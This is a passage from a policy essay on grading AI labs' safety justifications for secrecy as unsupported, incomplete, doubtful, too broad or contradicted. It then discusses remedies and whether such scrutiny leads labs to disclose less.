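| Unsupported | The reason is too vague to test, and the lab has not answered a specific question about it | Ask for a better reason | Anthropic's "public safety" footnote to Appendix 7.7, if the company declined to explain it |
| Incomplete | A document from around the time of the decision shows a motive that the lab left out | Ask for a corrected statement | Meta's 2025 letter on superintelligence |
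| Doubtful | Several signs with separate causes make a pretext about as likely as not | Have a third party check the material and the records of the decision | LinkedIn's privacy argument against hiQ |
| Too broad | The lab also withholds harmless material, or someone has shown that a milder measure works | Release the harmless part | The Air Force's claim over the B-29 accident report |
| Contradicted by the lab's own record | Documents by people involved in the decision show that safety did not influence it | Penalise the lab, if the law forbids the false statement | Apple's security warnings about payment links |

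An outsider can grade a reason as too broad without judging the lab's motive, and can combine that grade with another. Birch's reason would not count as doubtful, because Birch's refusal and its change of reason together count as only one sign. The outsider could still ask Birch to try the milder measure. If the evidence supports the lab, the outsider should publish that as prominently as a finding against it.

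The most serious grade requires more than proof that the danger was small, because a lab can believe a bad argument. Seyfarth Shaw's *Ismael v. Roundtree*, a law firm's summary of the Atlanta court's decision from December 2025, stresses that the final question is what the employer intended, not whether the worker can discredit its explanation. But outsiders do not have to prove malice. In Murray's case, the Supreme Court held that he had to show that his complaint contributed to his dismissal, not that UBS bore him ill will. Similarly, an outsider can report that safety did not influence a decision without accusing the person who wrote the announcement of lying.

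The choice of remedy also depends on how the motives combined, though publication should never be used as a punishment. If either motive alone would have led the lab to keep the secret, a lab that admits its commercial motive will probably still keep it, and an outsider can expect little beyond a corrected statement. A lab that needed both motives may change its decision once somebody removes one of them. For example, it might show its reasoning traces to an auditor who signs an enforceable promise not to train on them. If the lab's only motive was commercial, arguing about the danger is pointless, and the outsider would do better to offer payment or press for a legal duty to disclose.

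### Whether scrutiny teaches labs to say less

Labs might respond to this scrutiny by explaining less. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited competition as a reason for withholding details, and the company drew considerable criticism for its secrecy. Two years later it was answering most questions about how it built a model with "Not disclosed". Nobody has shown that the criticism caused the change, but a cautious lawyer could easily conclude that explaining less is safer. METR's early-2026 report also suggests that labs share more when scrutiny is limited. METR got more access than before on terms that let companies leave quietly, and it acknowledges that it did not design the exercise to provide robust accountability.

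This is a strong objection to penalties for voluntary statements. Suppose labs volunteer 100 safety reasons and ten are pretexts, in line with the middle starting estimate. If the threat of a fine silenced all ten pretexts and half of the other 90 reasons, the public would lose 45 reasons that were at least partly true to get rid of ten false ones. The labs that stayed silent would probably include the most careful ones, since they have the most cautious lawyers.

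The objection is weaker where a law requires the lab to give a reason, as SB 53 does for redactions, because the lab can't stay silent. It can still give a vague stock reason or a long list of possible dangers. The "unsupported" grade discourages this somewhat, since a lab gains little from a reason that outsiders report they cannot test.

Outsiders can also make it easier for labs to be candid. A lab that admits a commercial motive should get credit for it, and outsiders should not quote the admission as if they had exposed the lab. A lab that corrects its reason before anyone disproves it should face no penalty for the original one. Some labs will still decide to explain less, and outsiders would then lose evidence they need. Outsiders should therefore respond to voluntary statements with questions and published grades, and reserve penalties for false statements that the law already forbids.
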